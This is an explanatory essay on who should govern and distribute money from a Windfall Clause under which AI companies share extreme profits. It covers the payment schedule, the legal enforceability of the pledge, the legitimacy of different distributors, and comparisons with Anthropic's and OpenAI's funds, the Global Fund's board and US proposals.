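# Who should govern the money from a Windfall Clause, and what would make its distribution legitimate

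## What is the Windfall Clause, and what did it leave undecided about the money?

The Windfall Clause is a proposal for sharing the wealth that artificial intelligence (AI) may create. A company that adopts it makes a binding promise, well in advance, to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe developed the idea at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) explains how much a company might pay and why a court would enforce the promise. It offers some considerations and three sketches on who should receive the money and who should decide how to spend it, and the researchers invited others to continue the work.

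The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argued for a "common good principle", under which people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. In *The Windfall Clause*, a 2019 talk with the same title as the report, O'Keefe presented the Clause as a way to serve that principle. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe recalled that researchers at the Oxford institute had liked the idea for some time but had not pursued it because they were unsure it was legal. Company directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for another's benefit and not their own, and a promise to give away a fortune might breach it. O'Keefe took up the question as an intern in the summer of 2018 and concluded that the promise was lawful.

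The AI company OpenAI was one of five funders of the research, and it employed O'Keefe by the time the report appeared. The authors disclosed both facts.

"The Windfall Clause" responds to the worry that AI might replace human labour in most tasks while a handful of companies, in a handful of countries, collected the proceeds. Money from the Clause could support people who lose their work through no fault of their own, and give countries without a leading AI company some stake in the technology's success. The paper argues that companies could expect more public goodwill, easier recruitment, and a lower risk of punitive regulation or expropriation. As a precedent for that last motive, it cites Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which had made embarrassingly large profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo and in 1946 offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor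 turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues thought windfall profits unlikely but not implausible, and wrote that they were not very confident that companies should adopt the Clause at all. They did think timing mattered, because the promise costs a company little while enormous profits are a remote prospect, but becomes expensive once the company can see them coming, which gives it less reason to sign.

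### From signature to payment

A company that agrees to the Clause, called a signatory, makes its contract with a distributor, the body that will receive the money and either spend it or pass it on. The distributor holds the contractual right to payment, so it matters long before there is any money to distribute. American courts generally enforce promises to donate even when the donor gets nothing in return. California and New York also require that somebody has acted on the promise, and the paper proposing the Clause suggests that setting up a distributor would meet this requirement.

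Shareholders might still sue. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, they would probably have three years from the signing to do so. The paper predicts that such a suit would fail, because courts judge directors by what a decision could reasonably be expected to cost when they made it. Its example is a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, that obligation had a present cost of about $649 million, some 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015.

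The signatory may then owe nothing for many years. Each year it compares its pre-tax profits, including those of its subsidiaries, with gross world product, the total value of what the world economy produces in a year. *The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good* treats annual profits of 1% of gross world product or more as windfall profits, and reports finding no company in history that had earned so much. The payment schedule works like income tax bands, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit. The rates in the paper are illustrative, and the final schedule was expected to look different.

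Their worked example is set in 2060, around the date by which AI researchers in one survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. A forecast by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put gross world product in that year at $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. In the example, one signatory earns $5 trillion, a figure chosen for convenience.

| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate on that slice | Part of the $5 trillion in the slice | Payment |
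|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| Total | | $5 trillion | $488.12 billion |

The company keeps about 90% of its profit, and the distributor still receives more in one year than all Americans gave to charity in 2018. This payment was about a tenth of the US federal budget at the time. If the company earned as much the next year, the distributor would receive the same amount again.

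Nearly all of that money comes from the 20% slice. The 1% slice is mainly practice. Saudi Aramco, the only company whose 2018 profits reached it, would have owed roughly $250 million on earnings of $111 billion. *The Windfall Clause* favors small early payments partly because they would let a distributor set up its procedures while little was at stake, when the people negotiating them would be more likely to argue on the merits than for their own advantage. That seems right, but a board that has handled a few hundred million dollars has not shown that it can handle a few hundred billion, and within the 20% slice every further trillion dollars of profit adds $200 billion to the payment.

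In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe leaned towards a trigger based on a company's stock market value, which managers have less incentive to push down than reported profit. The 2020 report also raised the possibility of payment in non-voting shares, which would give the distributor part ownership of the company but no control over it.

### Four considerations for a distributor

O'Keefe also said in that interview that a body with this much to spend starts to resemble a government more than a charity. A foundation that chooses badly wastes a donor's money, but a distributor on this scale could decide which countries get hospitals. O'Keefe gave this as the reason accountability and legitimacy matter more here than in ordinary philanthropy, where discussion tends to focus on effectiveness.

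O'Keefe and colleagues listed all three as considerations for a distributor, along with a fourth, buy-in from firms. Effectiveness, in its broadest form, means doing the most good with each dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues also allowed a narrower aim, undoing the particular harms that AI causes, such as unemployment.

Accountability means that decision-makers must explain themselves to others who can correct, punish or remove them. The Windfall Clause report calls for it because the Clause is partly meant to limit powerful actors' influence over the money. The measures it lists are written reasons for key decisions, approval of every transaction by at least two people, rewards for whistleblowers, enforceable fiduciary duties and outside review.

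On legitimacy, they argued that everyone should have some voice in how the money is used, since it is for everyone. People might elect some or all of the decision-makers, or have a right to challenge the management in court. International organisations might also have some influence over the spending. They included firm buy-in because nobody can force a company to sign. Publicly celebrating signatories would help, and so might giving them some influence over how the money is spent.

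"Legitimacy" has two meanings. Normative legitimacy is a body's right to decide for others, and perceived legitimacy is people's acceptance that it has that right. The difference matters for design because good publicity could make a fund popular even if nobody outside one boardroom had a say in it, and a fairly elected council could be widely distrusted. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) used the perceived sense in *The Windfall Clause*, a short conference version of the work. They wanted a distributor whose spending people "feel" is fair. The 2020 report makes a normative argument that all people should have a voice because the money is meant for them. But when it discusses particular distributors, its test is "broad approval from ultimate beneficiaries", which is perceived legitimacy.

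*The Windfall Clause* warned that the four considerations would sometimes conflict, and a footnote to its first sketch gives an example. The projects that do the most good per dollar are mostly in the world's poorest countries. The report cited the charity evaluator GiveWell, which rated malaria prevention and deworming above even direct gifts of cash. A distributor that cared only about effectiveness would send nearly all the money to such places. People elsewhere might then reject a scheme that gave them nothing, even if it did more good than any alternative. The report suggested guaranteeing every country a set amount each year, possibly in proportion to its population.

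Reserving money for rich countries wins acceptance, but a dollar spent there will usually do less good than it would in a poor country. Somebody has to make the political judgement of how much good to give up for that acceptance. The objection from richer countries is also not always mere self-interest. An office worker in Canada who has lost a career to AI has a claim under the narrower aim of repairing AI's harms, while a family in Malawi without mosquito nets has the stronger claim under the broader one. Someone has to decide which aim the fund serves before effectiveness can settle who should get the money.

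### What the authors settled and what they left open

Critics might object that the Clause leaves advanced AI in private hands, since it shares profits but not control of the technology. The paper is sympathetic to this objection but sets the question of control aside. In response, it makes its firmest statement about the money, that the power to decide who benefits should extend "beyond private hands" through a legitimate and accountable mechanism.

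This rules out a company deciding alone who gets the money, but not a company taking part in the decision. The proposal's ideas for winning companies' support include giving them some influence, but it does not specify how much they could have before the decision was in effect private again.

They also left the role of governments open. They granted that measures from democratic institutions are often more legitimate than private ones, and that a private contract cannot stop a state from taxing the windfall. But they worried that national taxes mostly benefit the taxing country's own citizens, and that the companies concerned will probably be based in countries that are already rich. They tentatively recommended that a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax should replace the Clause, but that a poorly designed national tax should not. They suggested that an independent global body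 might judge whether a tax should replace the Clause, but did not say who would appoint that body.

An appendix sketches three possible distributors. The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a panel of experts making grants to the projects that most improve welfare worldwide. The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. In the AI for Good Fund, an oversight body would fund and supervise specialised teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that these are only sketches, and that the eventual distributor might be one of them, a mixture, or "something else entirely".

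They did not say who would appoint the people in charge of any of the three. Popular election was among their options, but they did not say who would run the election or whether it would fill every post. They suggested that "some or all individuals" might have the right to sue, which could mean anything from a few designated watchdogs to everyone in the world.

They also asked, but did not answer, whether each state should get an equal share, whether shares should be proportional to population, and whether poorer states should get more or get it sooner. If $488 billion were split equally among the 193 member states of the United Nations, Tuvalu, with around ten thousand people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion, would each get about $2.5 billion. If it were split equally among eight billion people, each person would get about $61.

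O'Keefe returned to these gaps and identified others in a July 2020 blog post, *AI Benefits Post 5*. The group that decides could sit inside or outside the company, and its decisions could be binding or only advisory. An outside group would be less likely to favour the company's interests over society's. No existing institution can give everyone a say, because votes in the United Nations do not reflect population and many governments do not represent their citizens. A company could build its own democratic process, but O'Keefe doubted whether a private donor can legitimately design the procedure meant to hold it to account.

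AI companies have since begun to set up and propose their own funds without settling who will choose the beneficiaries, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026).

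## Should the company that pays also control the fund?

Companies can reasonably claim some say over the money. Nobody can force them to sign a Windfall Clause, and O'Keefe and colleagues include an inducement in each of their three sketches. The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund could require grantees to publicise the company's part in their projects. The AI for Good Fund could include AI companies on its oversight body, alongside national governments, development experts and elected representatives, because companies can judge whether a proposed use of AI would work. The Windfall Trust might one day buy the signatory or its assets, which would return some of the pledged money to the company's investors.

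These inducements differ in how much they cost the beneficiaries. Giving the company credit for a vaccine programme costs them almost nothing. A buyout would use their money to pay the company's shareholders, and a company with any hold over the trustees would be on both sides of the price negotiation. The AI for Good sketch also raises the possibility that a company could pay part of what it owes in AI services. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow this only when a team working for the fund asks for the services. This limit seems necessary, because otherwise a company could meet its obligation with spare computing time.

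An AI company's expertise justifies less influence over the fund than it may seem to. The company knows what its systems can do, but it has no special knowledge of whether a district in Malawi needs nurses more than diagnostic software. The fund can also take technical advice from people who have no vote on the grant.

A better argument for company control is that companies have to agree to the clause, but this mostly justifies giving them influence before they sign. At that stage a company can bargain over the fund's purpose, rule out grants to its competitors and secure public recognition. Once it has signed, it owes the money whether or not it likes the next grant. If it also wants to choose the grants, it is asking for something closer to an ordinary corporate giving programme.

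### The objection from democracy

Some political philosophers object to large-scale giving even when the donor spends well. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich of Stanford University argues that a very large gift is an exercise of power over public life, which citizens should scrutinise before feeling grateful for it. A foundation is not accountable to voters or customers. Its donor can fix its purposes for generations, and other taxpayers bear part of the cost through the tax deduction.

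In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings is more concerned with the relationships that giving creates. Even donors who choose wisely may be making a decision that citizens ought to make together, and people who depend on a donor's continued goodwill are not the donor's equals. If an AI company paid for a third of a small country's hospitals, the health minister might hesitate to back a fine against it, even if nobody at the company had ever mentioned the hospitals.

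Reich also partly defends foundations. Because they face neither elections nor quarterly earnings reports, they can pay for long and risky experiments, and governments can later adopt the ones that work. This is a good defence of a foundation that tests a new way of teaching children to read, but it is hard to apply to a distributor with a budget like a government's.

A stronger reply compares the gift with what would happen without it. The company's shareholders might keep the money, or the US government might tax it and spend it on Americans. A family in Malawi has no vote in Washington, so the tax would give that family no more say than the gift does. This seems to me a good defence of giving, but it doesn't justify the donor's control, because the company could make the same gift and let somebody else choose the recipients.

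The reputational benefit to the company, which critics of corporate giving object to, is harder to remove. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that Delaware courts have upheld corporate donations on the theory that goodwill benefits the company. Shareholders could more easily challenge a gift that brought the company nothing. A well-designed Clause would therefore let the company take credit for the size of the gift while somebody else decides where it goes.

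American courts do little to stop managers from steering gifts to causes they favour. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which a court struck down a company's donation, and reported that courts "apparently have no qualms" about managers' "pet charities". In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the Delaware courts approved a settlement that included Occidental Petroleum's donations to a museum for the art collection of Armand Hammer, the company's chairman. The two sides disputed whether the gift was 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%, and the court approved it without deciding which figure was right. Judges may look harder at a gift to a charity that employs the manager who approved it, but they have not found that a manager benefits merely by sitting on the charity's board.

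### Would a court protect the payments?

Suppose a signatory earns $5 trillion and a shareholder asks a Delaware court to block the $488 billion payment. To get an injunction, the shareholder must show that the directors are breaching a legal duty, that the payment would cause irreparable harm, and that fairness favours blocking it.

O'Keefe and colleagues expected the shareholder to lose on the first point, because the promise cost little when the directors made it. If the shareholder won that point, they wrote, the second might follow automatically, since Delaware courts appear to treat any threatened breach of fiduciary duty as irreparable harm. The case would then depend on fairness, and courts very rarely take contract rights away from an outsider who has done nothing wrong, as the distributor would be.

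Their main example is a 2012 case about the energy company El Paso, which had agreed to merge with Kinder Morgan and not to seek other buyers. The judge thought El Paso's shareholders would probably win on the merits, but refused to rewrite the agreement because Kinder Morgan had never accepted the terms the shareholders wanted. In the *Revlon* case of the 1980s, however, the court blocked a deal despite a friendly bidder's contract. Revlon had promised that bidder an option on valuable assets to keep a hostile bidder out. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the court did not see the friendly bidder as truly innocent, because it had helped Revlon exclude its rival.

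This argument applies poorly to a fund that the paying company owns. The fund is a separate legal person and can sign a contract, but its managers answer to the company and may be the same people who made the promise. A judge could reasonably see the fund as more like Revlon's friendly bidder than like Kinder Morgan.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. If the company stopped paying, someone at the fund would have to authorise a lawsuit, and the company could replace them. In *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in the interests of the parent and its shareholders. A manager who sued the parent for billions of dollars to give away would struggle to meet that standard.

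The company could change this in the fund's founding documents. Delaware gives limited liability companies (LLCs) wide freedom to write their own rules, so the company could appoint independent managers, give up its power to remove them, and let an outside charity enforce the promise. Without terms like these, a wholly owned fund probably lacks the protection that the 2020 argument relies on.

### Two funds and a trust

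Two AI companies now have bodies that can be compared with the 2020 sketches. None of these bodies rests on a binding promise to pay an outside distributor, so none is a Windfall Clause.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, is a working example of an independent body with power over an AI company, though Anthropic did not create it to distribute money.

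| | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the deciders? | Not announced in October 2026; Anthropic by default, as owner | The existing directors | The existing trustees |
| Who can remove them? | Anthropic, by default | Fellow directors, or a court | Terms end after a year unless renewed |
| Who can sue? | No outside beneficiary, by default | Mainly state attorneys general | Anthropic and some large, long-term shareholders, under terms described in 2023 |
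| What are the assets? | A planned 5% of Anthropic's shares, possibly more later | $167 billion, largely OpenAI stock | No money to give away; the right to elect four of seven directors |

#### Anthropic's fund and trust

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a wholly owned LLC, a form the company chose so that it could switch between kinds of giving. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, and the company gives the displacement of workers by AI as an example of a problem the fund could address. Anthropic ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The initial 5% needed shareholders' approval.

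The board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. The company had not disclosed that baseline when it announced the plan, and the result depends on how it counts the steps. If each step is a 50% rise on the one before, a tenfold increase contains five full steps and could bring the fund to 15%. If each step is half of the original baseline, the same increase contains eighteen steps and could bring it to 41%. The board could also decide to add nothing, whereas a Windfall Clause signatory would owe whatever the formula produced.

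Because Anthropic owns the fund, it also controls the shares until the fund sells them or gives them away. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund, and that LLCs face fewer disclosure requirements than charitable foundations. Anthropic promised to provide more detail on governance in the following months.

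Shareholder approval is a weak outside check when a company's founders control most of the votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, a company belonging to the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters after the sale, enough for the founders to carry an ordinary vote by themselves.

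The Long-Term Benefit Trust offers a better check, though an indirect one. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, though one of those seats requires additional approval (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). It can therefore shape the board that decides whether the fund grows. Its shares carry no claim on profits, and Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. A windfall distributor would do well to copy this financial independence.

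Its method of appointment is less suitable. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Anthropic (2026) presented the recent appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, as the Trust's own announcement. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported another appointment in October. These trustees may have excellent judgement, and expertise may be enough for electing a company's directors. But if they were dividing money among countries, the public would also need some way to choose or remove them.

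#### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal independence than Anthropic's fund because it controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint its directors. The New York Times put the Foundation's assets at $167 billion on 1 December 2026.

Although the Foundation and the company are separate institutions, every Foundation director except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring. A director who considers a grant for research into the harms of ChatGPT may therefore also have a duty to the company that sells it.

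As conditions of the restructuring, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, required the Foundation to keep control of the company and its safety committee to keep its authority over model releases. They also gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors without seats on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had joined its board. Two directors without company seats could raise objections, but they could not outvote the rest of a board of about eight. The conditions mostly concern control and safety, and leave the choice of grantees to the Foundation.

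OpenAI had also asked an outside group, the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission, for advice on its nonprofit. In July 2025 the commission recommended that the nonprofit keep its authority over the company, receive substantial resources quickly, operate openly and involve communities in its work. The Foundation now has the authority and the resources. Communities can advise it or apply for grants, but they cannot appoint or dismiss a director.

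The OpenAI Foundation's three initial priorities also show how hard it can be to separate public benefit from a company's interests. They are using AI to cure diseases, making society more resilient to AI's risks, and helping communities benefit from AI. These may all be good causes, and the AI for Good sketch has similar aims, but much of this work could also increase demand for AI. A board with no ties to an AI company might have spent more of the money on mosquito nets.

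By the same standard, neither company has given outsiders the power to choose who distributes the money. The Foundation is stronger on enforcement because state officials can sue if it abandons its charitable purpose. Those officials often have little incentive to sue, so the 2020 report also proposed contract plaintiffs, outside parties with a right to sue. Anthropic could match or exceed the Foundation's independence by writing suitable terms into its fund's governing agreement.

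### When the fund's wealth is the company's stock

Both funds depend on the value of the company whose effects they may need to address. If nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion is OpenAI stock, a regulation that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $1.67 billion. According to EconoTimes, the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the year from March 2026, so the loss would exceed that minimum. Its directors could believe the regulation was good for the world and still know that it would leave them less money for grants.

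Holding stock also has advantages for a distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested an ownership stake as one way to make a powerful signatory keep its promise, and the company's managers would owe the distributor the same duties they owe other shareholders. The stock would also gain value when the company prospers, which may be when displaced workers most need help.

O'Keefe and colleagues specified non-voting shares, partly because companies would resist handing over large voting stakes, but this would not remove the financial conflict. Anthropic's voting Class A shares and non-voting Class N shares have the same economic rights, so a fall in the price hurts holders of both equally. A distributor with non-voting shares would have as much reason to protect the company's profits as one with voting shares, and less power to correct the company's conduct.

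Selling the shares gradually would do more. A fund that sold 10% of its remaining shares each year and bought a broad range of other assets would hold about 48% of the original shares after seven years. But it would give up part of any later rise in the company's value, which might be the windfall it was meant to share. A fixed schedule, carried out by an outside manager, would at least prevent directors from delaying sales to support the share price.

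A distributor that received only cash under a Windfall Clause would still have some interest in the signatory's success, since a safety rule that reduced the company's profits would also reduce the payments. Selling shares cannot remove that conflict, but the distributor could reduce it by collecting from several signatories, saving part of each payment in unrelated assets, and paying its decision-makers fixed salaries.

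## How could people everywhere have a say?

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted everyone to have a voice in spending the windfall because the money is for everyone. This reason is weak by itself, since people who receive a charity's gifts do not usually get to run it. Political philosophers have tried to define more exactly when outsiders can claim a say in an institution's decisions, and two of their answers would lead to very different distributors.

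In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that a group cannot decide by vote who belongs to it, because someone must first decide who may take part in that vote. The all-affected principle avoids this problem by giving a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Goodin argued that this has to include everyone the decision might affect. Suppose a board can build clinics in Malawi or Bolivia, and chooses Malawi. If only Malawians count as affected, Bolivians had no claim to vote, although their votes might have changed the result. Goodin concluded that, in principle, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

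That conclusion suits a distributor that could spend its money anywhere, though it looks absurd for a parking rule in Leeds. Taken literally, it requires a worldwide vote, or at least decision-makers whom voters worldwide can remove.

Critics doubt that being affected by a decision is enough to give someone a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gives the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice matters greatly to all four, but none of them gets a vote. A windfall distributor differs because it holds money that a company has promised to use for everyone. But then people's claim to a say rests largely on that promise, and a company could reduce the number of people with a say by promising less. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose giving people power in proportion to what they have at stake. A family whose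 only clinic depends on the fund would then have more say than a dentist in Zurich, but someone would have to measure the difference in their stakes.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane set a more attainable standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They thought worldwide democracy was out of reach for now, and wanted a test that bodies such as the World Trade Organization could pass without it. Under their test, democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must respect basic human rights, do more good than any feasible alternative, and keep to its own procedures and stated goals. It must also give outsiders enough reliable information to judge its record and contest its aims.

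A distributor could meet this standard without holding an election. It would need the consent of democratic governments, open accounts, and a process through which journalists, charities and recipients could make it reconsider its goals. Relying on democratic governments' consent is awkward for a fund meant to serve everyone. Around seven in ten people live under autocracies, according to the V-Dem Institute, which rates the world's political systems, so other people's governments would be consenting for them. The comparison with alternatives may also be too easy to pass, because almost any honest fund would do better if the alternative is that shareholders keep all $488 billion.

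### Four routes to a voice

O'Keefe and colleagues listed four possible mechanisms: electing decision-makers, giving international organisations some influence, letting individuals sue, and using existing or new ways of finding consensus. They did not develop any of them in detail.

An election comes closest to what Goodin's argument requires. In India's 2024 election, an experienced commission ran a vote in which about 640 million people took part over six weeks. Many countries can elect one body if each organises its own poll, as they do for the European Parliament. A global distributor would have to rely on national governments in the same way, including governments that rig elections or hold none. It could leave those countries' seats empty, which would deny a say to people who already have little, or accept delegates whom those governments had in effect picked.

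Handing decisions to an existing international organisation would be much quicker, because it already has staff, members and rules, but the distributor would also take on that organisation's balance of power. Every state has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, while votes at the World Bank mostly depend on shareholdings, and rich countries hold the most shares. In both, people would have a say only through their governments' diplomats, if at all.

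A right to sue lets people correct decisions rather than make them. If the fund's managers owed a fiduciary duty to everyone, a farmer in Malawi could ask a court to stop them enriching themselves. But courts mostly ask whether trustees acted honestly and within their powers, and seldom whether a hospital would have been a better choice than a road. Few people would spend thousands of dollars on a lawyer to protect an equal share worth about $49 a year, so the right would be of little use without group lawsuits or a paid watchdog.

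The 2020 report pointed to the Sustainable Development Goals as an existing consensus. All members of the United Nations adopted these 17 goals in 2015, and a distributor could use them instead of inventing its own purpose. But countries could agree on the list partly because it does not rank the goals, so somebody would still have to choose between, for example, clean water and secondary schools.

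O'Keefe and colleagues were also enthusiastic about a newer method, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in *Liberal Radicalism* (2018). People give small sums to projects they like, and a central pool adds to their contributions. If the contributions to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)². If one person gives $100, the project receives $100, with nothing from the pool. If a hundred people give $1 each, it receives $10,000, of which the pool supplies $9,900. With windfall money in the pool, billions of people could direct the spending without electing anyone. But a fraudster who gives $1 under each of a hundred false identities gets the project the same $10,000, and people with no money to spare have no influence unless the fund first gives them some.

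Choosing people by lottery would avoid some of these difficulties. The 2021 Global Assembly brought together 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, to deliberate on the climate crisis. A similar panel could set a distributor's priorities at low cost and without national elections, but everyone else would have no way to dismiss it.

### Equal shares, votes and seats

Under the Windfall Trust sketch, trustees would hold the money for everyone in equal shares, and could pay it out or invest it for later generations. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped people would accept the trust because beneficiaries could hold the trustees to their legal duties. They described this as distributing the windfall "democratically", but the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust do not choose its trustees or vote on its payments. The sketch mentions only one possible vote, in which a majority of living beneficiaries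 might have to approve a buyout of the signatory. If the trust could organise that vote, it could also let people elect the trustees.

Trustees normally have to treat beneficiaries impartially, so they would need clear permission in the trust's terms before paying only the poorest. Without that permission, their safest course would be to send everyone the same small sum.

The 2020 report discusses an alternative to the Clause called the Sovereign Automation Fund. A government or nonprofit would acquire shares in AI companies, and everyone in the world might receive dividends and a vote over the pooled shares. Nobody could sell their vote or give it away.

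Russia's experience in the 1990s suggests why this condition matters. In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova describes how the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold the vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a small group of oligarchs ended up with the wealth. Czechoslovakia began a similar scheme slightly earlier and got better results, which Yelizarova credits to public education and a steadier economy.

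Votes in the pooled fund would help choose company directors, so people would gain some control over AI itself, which the Windfall Clause does not offer. O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to resist for the same reason. Many could use a "poison pill", a defence that typically makes it ruinous for an unwelcome buyer to acquire more than 10% or 15% of the shares. A fund that owned large stakes in rival companies could also face problems under competition law. The corporate structure of Alphabet, Google's parent, would make it impossible to buy a meaningful stake, and the founders' 50.1% of votes at Anthropic would be a similar obstacle. Even if the fund overcame these obstacles, hardly anyone would study a ballot on which they held one vote in ten billion, so whoever advised people how to vote would probably have most of the power.

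The AI for Good Fund would divide the seats on its oversight body between governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives. This body could merge, split or close the fund's specialised teams according to their results, but O'Keefe and colleagues did not specify how many seats each group would have or what voting rule would apply. If the four groups had equal seats and a simple majority decided, the governments, the companies and a single expert could outvote all the elected representatives.

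### How the Global Fund's board handles this

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has dealt with a similar problem since 2002. It raises money mainly from rich governments and spends it mainly in poorer countries. Its board has twenty voting seats. Eight go to donor governments, one to private foundations and one to companies. Of the other ten, seven go to developing regions and three to civil society, including one for people living with or affected by the diseases. Each constituency picks its own member.

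The board tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, a motion needs two-thirds of the members present in each group of ten. When everyone attends, four members of either group can block a decision, so neither donors nor recipients can force a decision on the other group. Under a similar rule, the elected representatives on the AI for Good board would have a veto if they held enough seats in one voting group.

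The Global Fund shows that an institution can share power with the people it serves without a world election, and it fits Buchanan and Keohane's standard much better than Goodin's. But its board members still represent enormous and varied populations. Donors also have influence beyond their ten seats, because they decide every few years how much to pledge.

The Global Fund has good reason to give donors half the votes, since they can stop paying. A windfall distributor should be easier to design, because companies that signed the clause would already owe the money under contract. It could give them one or two seats for their technical knowledge and leave most of the board to recipients and the wider public.

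### Who votes affects who gets paid

Choosing the voters may also settle how to divide the money. The payment in the 2060 example is about $488 billion, and the United Nations projects that roughly ten billion people will be alive around then. The poorest 800 million in the table match the approximate number of people the World Bank now counts as extremely poor.

| Rule | What each recipient gets |
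|---|---|
| Equal shares for ten billion people | About $49 |
| Equal shares for the poorest six billion | About $81 |
| Equal shares for the poorest 800 million | About $610 |
| Equal shares for 193 states | About $2.5 billion per state |

Under the last rule, a state with 10,000 inhabitants would receive about $250,000 per person, while a state with 1.7 billion would receive about $1.50 per person.

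A proposal to give every state an equal share could win easily in a body where each state has one vote. About four in five members of the United Nations have below-average populations, so they would get more from equal state shares than from equal personal shares. The 97 smallest states could form a majority with less than 5% of the world's people.

If everyone in the world voted for the plan that paid them the most, equal shares for every person would beat both equal shares for every country and a plan to pay only the poorest 800 million, which would give 92% of voters nothing. But equal shares for every person would lose to a plan to pay only the poorest six billion, if that plan were on the ballot, so whoever drafts the options also has considerable power. A panel of experts charged with doing the most good would probably reject all four plans and fund mosquito nets instead.

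People do not always vote in their own financial interest. A dentist in Zurich would hardly notice $49 and might vote to send it to Malawi, but a finance minister who stands to gain $2.5 billion has a much stronger reason to fight for it. This is an argument for asking citizens, either directly or through a panel drawn by lot, before asking their governments. The Clause could also fix the division in advance so that no later majority could change it, but then the company and whoever negotiated with it would have made the choice for everyone.

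### Should elected governments decide instead?

Elected governments already have much of what a new distributor would have to build. Voters can dismiss them, auditors and newspapers examine their budgets, and they can compel companies to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues noted that if governments proved better than charities at spending the money, a distributor could pass it on to them.

Giving people everywhere a say is hard because a government answers to its own citizens. Two American proposals from 2026 are generous, but only to the American public.

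OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggested a Public Wealth Fund that "provides every citizen" with a stake in AI-driven growth, as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI described this and the other ideas in the paper as "early and exploratory". It then discussed donating between 1% and 5% of its equity to the US government to start such a fund, according to the Free Press Journal, which cited the Financial Times. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share.

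At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, as Tom's Hardware calculated in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (2026). If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, each American would get about $6 a year. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as very preliminary and likely to need an act of Congress. Axios also pointed out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to restrict one of the company's models. Company-owned funds have the same conflict, but they do not regulate the company.

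Senator Bernie Sanders wants a far larger public share. In June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate, which would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in stock. Each company would issue enough new shares for the government to hold 50% of its equity. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving the existing owners' stake. His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000.

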